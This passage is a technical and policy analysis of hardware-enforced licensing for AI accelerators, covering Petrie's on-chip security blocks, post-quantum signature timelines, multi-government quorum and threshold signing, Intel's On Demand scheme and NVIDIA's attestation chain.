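Petrie also proposes blocks that do not use public-key cryptography. In one version, each block has its own 256-bit secret, and the authority has a copy. The authority combines the secret with the block's nonce using AES, a standard encryption method, and the block checks the result. AES is much faster than elliptic-curve signing, so issuing 23,000 licences a second would be a modest load.

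Petrie's estimate of the area needed for these blocks looks wrong. Petrie cites an AES circuit of 20 square micrometres on an older manufacturing process. That area fits only a few dozen logic gates, and even very compact AES circuits need a few thousand. The blocks might still be small enough to use in large numbers, but this figure does not show that they are.

Anyone who extracted a secret from one of these blocks could license only that block. The greater danger is at the authority, which would have to guard a secret for every block it licensed. If all 1,000 blocks on a million chips were of this kind, the list would contain a billion secrets and take up

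$$10^{9} \times 32 \text{ bytes} = 32 \text{ gigabytes}.$$

The list of secrets fits on a memory stick. A thief who copied it could license the whole fleet, and if the authority lost it, the blocks would stop for good. The authority could not lock the list away, because it would need the secrets to answer every request. A thief could also steal the secrets from the facility that wrote them into the chips.

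The authority could shrink the list by calculating each block's secret from one master key and the block's identity number. It would then have only one key to guard, but theft of that key would again expose every block. Alternatively, several organisations could each hold the secrets for some of the blocks on every chip. This would be easier than hardwiring different public keys, because the factory has to write a different secret into each block anyway.

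A third version uses no cryptographic algorithm at all. Each block has 10,000 secret bits, and its nonce specifies 50 of them that the licence must contain. Every licence therefore reveals part of the secret. Petrie allows for about 100 licences in five years, enough for one a month and 40 restarts, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits. Someone trying to forge a licence would then know about half of the 50 bits requested and have to guess the other 25:

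$$2^{25} \approx 34 \text{ million guesses}.$$

Trying them all at one guess a second would take about a year. Frequent restarts would use up the secret sooner. For a million chips with 1,000 such blocks each, the authority's list would grow to 1.25 terabytes. Petrie intends this version as a supplement to the others, in case someone finds a weakness in their cryptography.

### Elliptic-curve signatures after 2030

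Anyone with a quantum computer large enough to work out the authorisation key from an elliptic-curve public key could forge licences without breaking into anything. No such computer exists yet, but if one is built, a chip with a hardwired algorithm cannot switch to another algorithm.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will deprecate the vulnerable algorithms after 2030 and disallow them under its standards after 2035, according to its final plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). Users may continue to use deprecated algorithms at their own risk (Help Net Security, *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption*, 2026). The 2030 date applies to elliptic-curve keys of every approved size (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). The most sensitive federal systems must adopt quantum-resistant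 signatures by the end of 2031.

The timetable binds federal agencies, not every chip company, but it is still a problem for Petrie's main block, which uses an elliptic-curve algorithm. CNAS allowed 18 months to four years for development and, as Ansari reports, another four years for such controls to become widespread. Even if work began at the end of 2026, these blocks would become common only between 2032 and 2034, after NIST had deprecated the algorithm. If the licensing authority were a US agency, it might have to stop signing with that algorithm while many of the chips were still in use.

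NIST has considered a similar problem with devices that cannot update the code they use to check software signatures. MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* reports that such devices need quantum-resistant signatures from the start if they are to stay in service for many years. The same reasoning applies to a licence check built into a circuit.

Petrie wants some blocks to be quantum resistant but says that the public-key algorithms for this are still under review. NIST had already approved its first three quantum-resistant standards in August 2024, including two for signatures. Their main drawback is the size of their keys and signatures. Regenscheid (2026) lists a public key of 1,312 bytes and a signature of 2,420 bytes for ML-DSA-44, a version of one of these standards. A typical elliptic-curve signature is 64 bytes.

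At 2 billion licences a day, ML-DSA-44 would increase the signatures the authority sends out from 128 gigabytes a day to about 4.8 terabytes. A data centre with 100,000 chips would need 242 gigabytes for each round of licences, up from 6.4 gigabytes. That would still fit on a portable drive, so licences could still be delivered by hand. The harder problem is probably on the chip, because each block would need a larger public key and a more complicated circuit to check signatures. If each new block were ten times as large as the old one, 1,000 new blocks would use 0.5% of an H100.

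SLH-DSA, another family of quantum-resistant signatures, would suit licences less well. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* publication list includes an April 2026 draft of new versions of SLH-DSA for keys that make only a limited number of signatures. These might suit a key that occasionally authorises other keys, but not one that signs billions of licences a day.

Blocks with shared AES secrets have an advantage here because NIST continues to approve strong encryption of this type. A chip could combine them with ML-DSA blocks and perhaps some elliptic-curve ones. A quantum computer would then defeat only the elliptic-curve blocks, and the chip still would not work without licences for the others.

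### No prototype yet

Ansari rates hardware off-switches, like hardware-enforced licensing in general, as "requires R&D", the third of four levels of readiness. Petrie's quorum depends on control by several parties, which Ansari gives the lowest rating, "speculative", when it is applied to approving training runs. Ansari points out that nobody has settled how such a group would manage its keys or what should happen when a member fails to respond.

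Nobody appears to have published a prototype of Petrie's block since then. The closest work is a Princeton student project, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), which tested a different kind of kill switch in circuit designs for two GPU platforms.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), published two months before Petrie's paper, raises a more general objection to using the same chip to run AI and enforce the rules. Improving security may then require changes to the whole chip or its supply chain and may delay the chip's release, which manufacturers have little commercial reason to accept. The earlier paper therefore looks at separate verification hardware, which engineers could improve without redesigning the accelerator. Petrie's blocks use standard components, which reduces the difficulty, but correcting them would still have to wait for a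 new generation of chips.

Halting the whole chip may also be too drastic. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) object that a complete shutdown stops harmless work and creates a single point of failure, and they propose slowing the chip instead by restricting its memory system. In simulations of an older Nvidia accelerator, the A100, cutting one memory resource to an eighth reduced performance on some AI tasks by up to 80%. A licensing scheme could use such restrictions in place of a complete halt, so that a lost key or a broken network would slow honest owners instead of stopping them. But a command to impose or lift a restriction would still need authentication, and Ma and Forzani leave open who should have the power to give it.

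## Licences that several governments must approve

Whoever signs the licences can stop the chips from working, and rival states are unlikely to leave that power to one government. A short memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), proposed that governments share this power. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) worked out a first design the same month in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds research for the British government, commissioned a fuller, three-part version, dated April 2025.

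*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor" between it and the outside world. This processor can inspect what enters and leaves the accelerator, check how the owner is using it, and block its use. The processor's rules are in its firmware, so governments could change them as AI changes.

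Under Petrie's earlier firmware design, a quorum of regulators could sign the licences, but one manufacturer still signed the firmware that checked them. In the newer design, the governments would also sign the firmware. They would still depend on the factory to put the right public keys into each guarantee processor, so Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call for international supervision of production. One check they propose is to test one finished device in a thousand, chosen at random, which would give a 63% chance of picking at least one device from a doctored batch of 1,000.

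### Which decisions need consent

The reports leave the exact voting rules open, but suggest different ones for different decisions:

| Decision | Whose consent | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| New rules or firmware for all chips | All approving states, or a large majority | The old version stays until it expires |
| A longer life for the current firmware | One approving state, or a majority | Chips lock, or fall back to a basic set of tasks |
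| A very large training run | Several states | The run cannot start |
| A licence for ordinary use | Any one state, a majority, or all | The chip stops when its licence runs out |

Aarne and Petrie expect the approvers to be a few major states or blocs, with smaller states perhaps sharing one seat. Each firmware version would expire after, say, three months, so owners could not ignore a new rule for long.

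### How a chip counts signatures

The simplest way to check for consent is to have each government sign separately. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give a short program for this. It checks firmware updates, but the same method would work for licences:

1. Each government creates its own pair of keys. The guarantee processor stores all the public keys, each with its government's name.
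2. A government that approves an update signs a short code calculated from the whole file. Any change to the file would change the code.
3. The chip's owner collects the signatures and delivers them with the update.
4. The guarantee processor calculates the code for itself. It ignores signatures from anyone not on its list and counts each government only once. It checks each remaining signature against that government's public key.
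5. Once it has counted enough valid signatures, it accepts the update.

Anyone who sees the signatures can tell which governments approved, but not why another government's signature is missing. Petrie and Aarne point out that proving a government did not sign something would probably require evidence from every device that contains its secret key.

With five governments and a quorum of three, the chip has to store five public keys and check three signatures. Elliptic-curve signatures would require 320 bytes for the keys and 192 bytes for the signatures. The quantum-resistant ML-DSA-44 would require 6,560 bytes for the keys and 7,260 bytes for the signatures. A single guarantee processor could easily handle either scheme, unlike the thousands of small security blocks in Petrie's 2025 off-switch.

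An update can also change the list of governments or the size of the quorum. Governments can therefore replace a stolen key if enough honest ones can still sign and owners install the update. But a thief with a quorum of keys could sign an update that removes the governments from the list.

### One signature from several shares

With a threshold signature, the governments hold shares of a single authorisation key, and a quorum of them can sign a licence without ever assembling the key. The chip therefore needs only one public key and checks only one signature.

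The method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola, while two do not. For a quorum of three, the authorisation key $k$ is hidden in the formula

$$f(x) = k + ax + bx^2,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are random secret numbers. The first government's share is $f(1)$, the second's is $f(2)$, and so on up to $f(5)$. Any three shares determine $k$. For the first three governments,

$$k = 3f(1) - 3f(2) + f(3).$$

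For a toy key of 7, with $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the five shares are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. The first three recover the key as $30 - 45 + 22 = 7$. Real keys have about 77 digits. The arithmetic for them keeps only remainders after division by a large fixed number, so that two shares give no information about the key.

The governments could use these shares to make a Schnorr signature, a type of elliptic-curve signature that is easy to divide up. A single signer would calculate $s = r + ck$, where $r$ is a random number used once and $c$ is a number calculated from the licence and a public value that depends on $r$. Leaving out some protections against cheating, three governments would sign like this:

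1. All five create the shares together beforehand, each contributing random numbers, so that nobody ever has the whole key. If one government created the key and handed out shares, it could keep a copy.
2. The three that approve a licence each choose a random number and publish a value that depends on it. From these values and the licence, they all calculate the same $c$.
3. Each calculates its part of the signature. The first government's part is $r_1 + 3c\,f(1)$, the second's is $r_2 - 3c\,f(2)$, and the third's is $r_3 + c\,f(3)$.
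4. Somebody adds up the parts. The total is $r + ck$, which is an ordinary signature.
5. The chip checks it as if a single authority had signed.

The combined signature does not show which three of the five governments approved the licence. The three could keep their own record, but the chip's owner and the other two governments would have to trust it. Anonymity might protect a small state from pressure, but it would also let a coalition deny responsibility. For decisions this contentious, separate signatures look better unless the chip has no room for them.

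Petrie's security blocks might have no room for several governments' public keys, since the public key is part of the circuit. The blocks use ECDSA. Sharing ECDSA signing among governments is harder because the parts of a signature can't simply be added together, although cryptographers have found ways to do it. Sharing ML-DSA signing is harder still.

Sharing the key would also let the governments admit a new member without changing the chip, by issuing new shares of the same key. However, if three of the original five kept their old shares, they could still sign licences after leaving the group.

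### Three of five

Suppose that in a given year each of five governments has a 5% chance of having its key or share stolen and a 5% chance of becoming unavailable. Assume for now that each government's risks are independent of the others'. If one party held a single key, the risk would be 5% for theft and 5% for loss.

With a quorum of three, a thief needs at least three of the five. There are ten ways to choose three governments and five ways to choose four, so the chance is

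$$10(0.05)^3(0.95)^2 + 5(0.05)^4(0.95) + (0.05)^5 \approx 0.12\%.$$

Licensing also fails if at least three governments are unavailable, which has the same 0.12% chance. If all five must sign, the chance of theft falls to $0.05^5$, or about 0.00003%, but the chance that at least one government is absent and the licences stop is $1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$.

| Signatures needed | Chance of theft | Chance of loss |
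|---|---:|---:|
| One key, one holder | 5% | 5% |
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

A three-of-five quorum is about forty times safer than a single key in both respects. These are risks for one year, though, and a thief can collect keys over several. If the governments never replaced their keys or shares, each would have a 23% chance of theft over five years, and the chance that a thief had at least three would rise to about 8%. Replacing them every year and destroying the old ones would keep that chance near 0.6%. The keys or shares therefore need regular replacement even when nobody has noticed a theft.

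### When several holders fail together

Suppose each government still has a 5% chance of having its key stolen, but two percentage points of that come from a flaw in hardware or software that all five bought from the same supplier, which would expose every key at once. The chance of losing a quorum is then just over 2%, about 17 times the earlier figure. Requiring all five signatures instead of three barely reduces the risk, because the shared flaw accounts for almost all of it.

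Alliances can remove all the benefit of requiring several governments to approve a licence. If three of the five governments are close allies that keep their keys on one shared system, a single break-in gives the attacker a quorum, and a single breakdown stops the licences. Both risks are then back at 5%, the same as if one party held the only key. Even with separate systems, a powerful ally might persuade the other two to sign. It therefore makes more sense to count independent blocs than individual governments.

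Aarne and Petrie suggest a similar precaution inside the chip. Two rival blocs could each design and make a guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless both processors agreed. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they didn't expect the blocs to collude. But one faulty or sabotaged processor could stop the chip. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues had considered using three processors, with any two able to outvote the third.

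### Absence and refusal

The arithmetic treats a missing signature as bad luck. Short accidental absences are fairly easy to cope with, even under unanimity. Say each government is offline on 5% of days, at random. On any one day there is a 23% chance that the five cannot all sign. But the chance of failing on seven days in a row is only

$$0.226^7 \approx 0.003\%,$$

so a chip with a week's allowance would very rarely run out. A permanently lost key is more serious, but governments can reduce that risk with backups.

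Backups and longer licences do not solve the problem of a government deliberately refusing to sign, though longer licences give the other governments more time to negotiate. A government is most likely to refuse during a crisis, when its signature matters most, and it can keep refusing until it gets what it wants.

A chip cannot distinguish a government that refuses to sign from one that is unreachable, so the governments could agree to treat a missing signature as consent after, say, 30 days. The chip would then need a trustworthy clock and a rule that accepted fewer signatures after the deadline. An attacker could exploit that rule by forcing a cautious government offline until the deadline passed. If a missing signature counted as refusal instead, the same attack would stop the chips.

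### Vetoes and coalitions

If a decision needs $t$ of $n$ signatures, any $t$ governments can approve it and any $n - t + 1$ can block it. Aarne and Petrie give the blocking number as $n - t$, but that is one too few, because the remaining $t$ governments can still approve the decision.

If approval must be unanimous, any one government can block a decision. For new rules this is mainly a protection, because no group can impose restrictions that one of the approvers considers abusive. The drawback is that the most risk-tolerant approver in effect sets the safety standard. Unanimity is much more dangerous for licences and expiring firmware, because any one government can stop every chip in the world by doing nothing.

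A government that refused to sign a licence would normally stop its own chips as well as everyone else's. But if it had secretly found a way around the controls, it could refuse to sign and keep its own chips running while everyone else's halted. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest requiring unanimity for new rules but a lower quorum for extending the current ones. If the approvers could not agree on an update, the chips would continue under the old rules.

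The lower quorum creates its own problems. If one signature could extend the old firmware, a government could publicly approve stricter rules and secretly extend the looser ones for a hidden data centre. Chips there could not detect that newer rules existed. Requiring a majority would prevent this, but with only three approvers, any two could threaten to let the firmware expire unless the third met their demands. Attestation could show which version a chip was running, though a government might claim that the chips in its hidden data centre had been lost in transit. Each government could also keep its key in a device that numbers everything it signs and rejects conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

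Majority rule puts outvoted governments at risk. When licences name particular chips, three of five governments could license their own chips and refuse licences to the other two. They could also pass a rule that slowed a type of chip used mainly by one rival, perhaps to make that rival share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on vetoes for this reason. They also see a case for majority rule, because it would let the other states restrain one that was becoming too powerful. A state might accept this if it could not predict whether it would be the one restrained.

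For ordinary licences, Aarne and Petrie suggest accepting a signature from any one of several major states. No state could then shut down another's chips unless all the others agreed and the victim had no signing key of its own. This protects well against abuse, but it would not enforce a pause on any state that could sign for itself. A smuggler would need to deceive or steal from only one authority, and in the five-government example the annual chance of theft is 23%. The rule seems suitable for keeping chips from outsiders, but only if every signer is careful.

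A fallback would make all these disputes less damaging. Petrie and colleagues describe a "baseline ruleset" that would always let a chip run in a small cluster, or run models that the authorities had permanently approved. Most chips that only serve finished models might then need no licence. But owners could refuse to install corrections to the baseline, so any mistake in it, such as approving a model that later proves unsafe, might be permanent.

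Aarne and Petrie also model whether two rival blocs would keep to an agreement. They give cooperation a value of 1 and winning an AI race a value of 1.5, and assume a 10% chance that a race ends in catastrophe. If $w$ is the chance that the first bloc to break the agreement wins the race, breaking it pays only when

$$1.5 \times 0.9 \times w > 1,$$

which means $w$ must be above 74%. If winning were worth 2 instead of 1.5, 56% would be enough, so the conclusion depends heavily on a value nobody can measure. Locks on chips could raise $w$, because a bloc that escaped them would be racing against one still bound by rules it could not change alone. Aarne and Petrie therefore think that an agreement to verify each other's conduct, without such locks, would probably be more stable. The exception is if breaking the rules for even a few hours could bring decisive power.

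### A precedent from nuclear weapons

In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from arming a weapon without the right code. They have to stop a thief or a disobedient officer without stopping a crew that has genuine orders. Many of the early ones were for American weapons stationed with allied forces in Europe, because Washington wanted to keep control of them.

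A licensed chip has to meet the same two demands but otherwise has little in common with a nuclear weapon. One government controls the nuclear codes, and the two people who must act together belong to the same armed forces, whereas the chip proposal needs rivals to cooperate. A nuclear weapon can also stay locked for decades without causing any disruption, while a chip is useless unless it has permission to run throughout its working life. Finally, soldiers guard the weapon, but the chip belongs to the owner it may have to restrain.

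### What nobody has built

The 2024 memo expressed hope for convincing prototypes of the whole flexible system by the end of 2025. Work had begun on a demonstration unit made from ordinary parts for under $5,000, though its designers did not expect it to meet all the security requirements. In April 2026, Ansari reported in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that no prototype existed for shared control of training runs. Besides key management and unresponsive members, Ansari lists two other unsettled questions: how to choose the signatories and how much delay their approval would add.

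Delay matters little for a training run that lasts months, but it could matter a lot for licences that chips need every few days. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering frequent licences through a data diode, a link that lets data into a secure site but not out. The diode would reassure owners who worry about leaks, but it would not work with licences that depend on a fresh nonce, because the nonce must leave the site first.

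Counting signatures is easy, and the internet's domain name system already uses a quorum for its most important key. The enclosure and guarantee processor are much harder to build. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with the hardware built in would displace older chips in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work. They wanted the system ready by 2027, which would have meant adding parts to existing accelerators instead. They thought an outside team might develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million.

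Deciding who gets a key is a political problem that money would not solve. Ansari considers remote disabling politically "speculative", because many states would refuse to give others that much leverage over them, and China already objects to American control over the chips it buys. There are proposals to divide the power among several countries, but Ansari says nobody has designed one in detail.

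## Intel On Demand

Intel has already sold processors that check signed licences. Under its On Demand scheme, many fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors contained circuits that stayed off until the buyer paid to activate them. RAND's 2024 working paper used Intel's feature licences as a precedent for licensing AI chips. However, Xeons are general-purpose processors, and On Demand controlled only optional features.

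### From a Linux patch to a product

The scheme became public on 24 September 2021, when David Box, an Intel engineer, proposed a driver for it to the developers of the Linux operating system. A driver is software that lets an operating system communicate with a piece of hardware. *Documentation* (Box, 2021) called the technology Software Defined Silicon and described it as a way to activate features after manufacture. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, objected that the driver could attach to computers without the right hardware and break them. Box disagreed, but a few months later *Intel Software Defined Silicon* (Box, 2022) presented a reworked version that used another Intel driver to find the hardware first.

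This driver only passes files to the processor, which checks them itself, so a faulty driver might crash a server but could not forge a licence.

Linux included the driver from version 5.18 and could read the processor's usage meter from version 6.2, according to Phoronix's *Intel On Demand Driver Ready To Activate Your Licensed CPU Features*. By then Intel had renamed the scheme On Demand, which launched with the fourth-generation Xeons in January 2023. The optional features included circuits for compressing, encrypting and moving data and for speeding up databases, as well as larger areas of protected memory.

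ServeTheHome's *4th Gen Intel Xeon Scalable Sapphire Rapids Leaps Forward* printed Intel's explanation of the two ways to pay. Under the "activation" model, a customer bought a feature once, either with the processor or later. Under the "consumption" model, the customer could turn features on and off and paid according to use. Intel's product page listed six providers of the service, including Lenovo, HPE and Supermicro, but only some of them offered the consumption model.

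### One activation from order to power cycle

Lenovo's *Enable Intel® On Demand* gives instructions for activating a feature on a server the customer already owns:

1. The customer orders the feature and receives a purchase code by email.
2. The customer reads the processor's unique number, which Intel calls the Protected Processor Inventory Number, from the server's management software.
3. On Lenovo's website, the customer enters the purchase code, the processor's number, and the server's model and serial number. The website generates a file for that processor. Lenovo calls this file an "activation key", but it is a licence and not a cryptographic key.
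4. The customer downloads the file and loads it into the server. If there are several files for one processor, the customer must install them in the order they were acquired.
5. The processor checks the file and, if it is genuine, changes its own configuration.
6. The customer disconnects the server from the power and starts it again, and the feature becomes available.
7. The customer can then send Lenovo a report of the processor's state, though this is optional.

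Intel calls the licence in step 5 a "capability activation payload". The processor checks it with an "authentication key certificate", which must already be in the processor's permanent memory, according to the Linux kernel documentation (2022). Lenovo's customers didn't handle the certificate separately, so Lenovo's tools or the factory presumably installed it.

According to Intel's technical documentation (2022), a licence contains a type (one-time or metered), an identity number, the processor's number and a list of features. A licence for a single feature is 68 bytes long, excluding the signature. The format has no nonce, which makes sense for a permanent purchase because installing the same licence twice gains the customer nothing. It also has no expiry date or limit on use, although a limit would easily have fitted in the 28 spare bytes after each feature, which the signature covers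 and the firmware ignores.

If a processor failed, the customer could move its features to a replacement by giving Lenovo both processors' numbers and installing a new file. Lenovo's instructions include no step for removing the licence from the old processor. Intel's format marks each stored licence as valid or invalid, so there may have been a way to cancel one. But Lenovo apparently didn't need proof of cancellation before it issued the replacement. That is reasonable when the old processor is broken and the feature is cheap, but a licensing authority for AI chips would have to worry about owners who reported working chips as broken.

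### Two levels of keys

Intel's documentation describes a counter for key certificates that fail a check, so the processor also checks the certificate before accepting it. Intel doesn't name the key used for this check, but presumably built it into the processor. If so, one key approves certificates and another signs licences.

This arrangement could solve one of the problems with Petrie's security blocks, whose public key is built into the circuit. The key that approves certificates could stay offline almost always, while the licence-signing key was used on a connected server. If someone stole the licence-signing key, Intel could presumably issue a certificate for a new one without changing the processor. However, smugglers would not install the new certificate, just as they would not install firmware updates.

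The documentation is less clear about who held the licence-signing key. The processor stores a short code calculated from the "OEM's" key. An OEM, or original equipment manufacturer, is usually the company that builds the server, such as Lenovo, but Intel might have signed licences on the server makers' behalf. The documentation also does not explain how the secret keys were protected. No theft appears to have become public, but this is weak evidence of good security, because a thief who used a key sparingly might have gone unnoticed.

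A stolen key would also have been worth much less than the key to a fleet of AI chips. The thief could have given away features Intel wanted to sell. If Intel had lost the key instead, it could not have sold new activations until it replaced the key, but customers would have kept the features they had bought.

Some technical limits would matter more for licences that need constant renewal. The processor's memory can be updated only a limited number of times, and Intel provided warnings at 50%, 75% and 90% of that limit. Each processor accepts at most seven new certificates or licences before someone has to turn the power off and on again. Box's driver rejects any file larger than 1,016 bytes. That limit is ample for the elliptic-curve signatures Intel used, but it is less than half the size of a quantum-resistant ML-DSA-44 signature.

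### A meter that counts up

The meter, which Intel added for customers who paid by use, keeps one running total of the time the processor has been on and a separate total for each metered feature. The default unit is one second. Each total is a 32-bit number, so it has room for

$$\frac{2^{32}}{60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365.25} \approx 136 \text{ years}.$$

A licensing authority could use such a meter to find stockpiled licences. If it has issued ten licences for one chip, each good for 18 days of running time, and the meter shows that the chip has run for only 30 days since the first was issued, the owner must still have 150 days' worth. The authority could then refuse to issue more. This is close to what Petrie wanted attestation to reveal, but Petrie's firmware would report which licences the chip had used, whereas Intel's meter reports how long the chip has run.

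Intel's meter counts up usage so that a provider can send a bill. As far as the documentation shows, it could not enforce a usage allowance, which counts down and stops the chip at zero. On Demand had a licence, a meter and a way to keep a feature switched off, but the documentation describes no connection between the meter and the switch. Connecting them would take little extra logic, but it would give owners another reason to attack the meter, because a slow count would then get them more computing as well as a smaller bill.

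### Checking the licences and the meter

An On Demand processor can produce a "state certificate", which lists its licences, and a "meter certificate", which contains its usage totals. Despite their names, Intel's documentation does not describe either of them as signed. The signature comes from a separate attestation service, based on an industry standard called the Security Protocol and Data Model. The service works roughly like this:

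1. A security component in the server asks the processor for a certificate that establishes its identity.
2. It sends the processor a challenge, to which only a processor with the matching secret key can respond correctly.
3. It asks for two measurements, which are short codes calculated from the memory that contains the licence records and the memory that contains the meter records. The processor can sign these if asked.
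4. Someone who also has the two records can calculate the codes again and compare them with the signed ones. If an owner had edited a record, its code would no longer match.

For a governance licence, the server would have to pass the signed measurements on to the authority. The authority could then require a recent report before issuing each new licence, as Petrie suggests, and if an owner refused to send one, the chip would soon stop working. Lenovo could not put this pressure on a customer who had bought a feature permanently, and it made the state report optional.

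The measurements cover only the licences and the meter. An authority would need other evidence to establish who owned the chip, where it was or what it was computing.

### What a failure cost the customer

After a one-time activation, the customer never had to contact Intel or Lenovo again. Lenovo's sample output shows no expiry date for the activated features. A month-long outage of Lenovo's website would have delayed new activations without affecting existing ones. In a scheme with 18-day licences, the same outage could stop every chip whose owner had no spare licence.

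Permanent licences also left Intel with little control after the sale. HPCwire's *Intel's Rental Service on Chips Could Face Buyer Backlash* (2023) pointed out that Intel might have no access to servers in customers' own buildings, which could make it difficult to switch features on and off. A patent application, *Software Defined Silicon Implementation and Management* (Bartfai-Walcott and colleagues, 2022), describes a processor that could deactivate features when it received a licence over a network, but this does not show that anyone sold one. An owner could block such a licence by disconnecting the server, so the governance proposals rely instead on licences that expire.

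Intel's activation process would not work well with frequent renewal, because the processor had to lose power before a new feature became fully active. If an AI chip with 18-day licences worked the same way, its owner would have to shut it down about 20 times a year, interrupting its work each time. Petrie's 2024 firmware avoids this by loading the next stored licence when the old one runs out.

A failed activation also had mild consequences. A processor without a valid licence still worked as an ordinary Xeon, so a lost file or a faulty check disabled only one optional feature. An unlicensed AI chip would stop working completely under Petrie's designs and be nearly useless under RAND's.

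On Demand is good evidence that a large manufacturer can build licence checks into a commercial processor and deliver licences for individual chips through ordinary resellers. It also shows that the same product can include meters and attestation. It is much weaker evidence that these checks would withstand a serious attack. Customers took part by choice, and anyone who disliked the terms could buy a model with the features already active or go to another manufacturer. A cheat could gain at most the price of a few features, whereas a state cut off from AI chips could justify spending millions on breaking the checks.

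After Intel archived the project, Killian still hoped that somebody would find a way to unlock the processors (*Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*). This suggests that no method was widely known. But few people may have wanted to open the lock, so it could have survived without being strong.

### Withdrawal without a stated reason

TechSpot reported that Intel archived the scheme's public code repository on 10 November 2025 and no longer planned to support the project, though others could copy and develop the code. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* reported that Intel had also removed most of the On Demand documents from its website. Killian adds that the next generation of processors, Xeon 6, doesn't have On Demand. Intel launched Xeon 6 in 2024, so it had probably lost interest in the scheme well before it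 archived the code.

Intel does not appear to have said why it ended On Demand. TechRadar's *Widely panned is an understatement* found little public explanation and no real announcement, so the available explanations come from the press. TechRadar says that customers, especially cloud companies, refused to pay for circuits they already had. Tom's Hardware similarly reports complaints about paying twice and doubts that the scheme ever became popular. ServeTheHome had raised the problem at launch, noting that Intel was not selling the basic processors at a discount.

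These explanations are plausible, but none is supported by sales figures. Intel was also cutting costs and closing many other open-source projects at the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel shutters open source evangelism program and archives key community projects*, so the archiving could have been part of that. The absence of On Demand from Xeon 6 is better evidence that Intel had given up on the product itself.

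Buyers disliked a lock on optional features, and they would probably dislike a lock on the whole chip much more. A free governance licence would avoid only the complaint about paying twice. This supports the view that manufacturers will not introduce governance licences unless a government requires them or offers something valuable in return.

Customers who had bought features permanently could keep using them after Intel withdrew, but they might be unable to move them to a replacement processor once the providers closed their websites. If a manufacturer abandoned a scheme with expiring licences, every chip would stop working within weeks unless somebody else took over the signing. The authority could prepare a permanent licence for each chip and keep it in reserve, but anyone who stole those licences would not need the authorisation key.

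## The keys already inside NVIDIA accelerators

NVIDIA's data-centre accelerators do not need a licence to run but already contain much of what licensing would require. Each has its own secret key, runs only signed firmware, and can prove both facts to an outsider. NVIDIA developed these features for confidential computing, which protects a customer's data and AI models from whoever operates the computer. For example, a bank that rents accelerators from a cloud company may want proof that the chips are genuine and their firmware is unaltered before it sends them anything secret.

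NVIDIA publishes little about how the parts work together. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of it from patents, published driver code and experiments on H100s, part of NVIDIA's Hopper generation. The procedure for attesting a single chip is identical on Hopper and the newer Blackwell generation, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

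### A secret in every chip

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a different secret key into fuses in each chip. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* states that the chip never exposes this key to software, firmware or the computer around it. The matching public key appears in a certificate, which is a signed statement of whose key it is.

A chain of five certificates connects the chip to NVIDIA. It starts with NVIDIA's root certificate, followed by certificates for the chip model, the facility that gives chips their identities, and the individual chip. The chip itself signs the fifth certificate with its device key. That certificate covers the attestation key, which the chip uses to sign reports.

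The chip calculates its attestation key from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, so altered firmware would produce a different key.

### Which firmware may run

NVIDIA has built firmware checks into its data-centre chips since the V100, two generations before the H100, and later added a way to revoke firmware. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that Hopper and Blackwell chips run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and that the hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset.

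Some H100 boards also have a separate security controller that checks the firmware first. According to NVIDIA's product brief, which Petrie quotes, this controller provides "rollback protection and key revocation". Key revocation presumably lets NVIDIA retire a stolen firmware-signing key without replacing the chip, although an uncooperative owner could refuse the revocation like any other update.

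Measurements give some protection if that happens. The chip would run the thief's firmware, but the firmware's measurements would not match the ones NVIDIA publishes. Attestation would reveal the change to anyone who asked for a report, as long as the start-up code that takes the measurements was genuine.

### One attestation

The bank can check a rented H100 using software that runs in a protected virtual machine, a part of the server that the cloud company cannot read.

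1. The software collects the five certificates, two from the chip and three from NVIDIA's driver. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver.
2. It checks the signatures up to the root. It also asks NVIDIA's revocation service about each certificate, and the service answers "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The sample answer in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for one day.
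3. It sends the chip a nonce. The chip returns a report that contains the nonce and 64 records of measurements, signed with the attestation key.
4. It checks the signature on the report and downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of correct measurements for that version of the driver and firmware.
5. It compares the two sets of measurements. A single mismatch means that the chip has failed.
6. If everything matches, the bank can mark the chip as ready and start its programs. It can also now send secrets, such as the key that decrypts an AI model.

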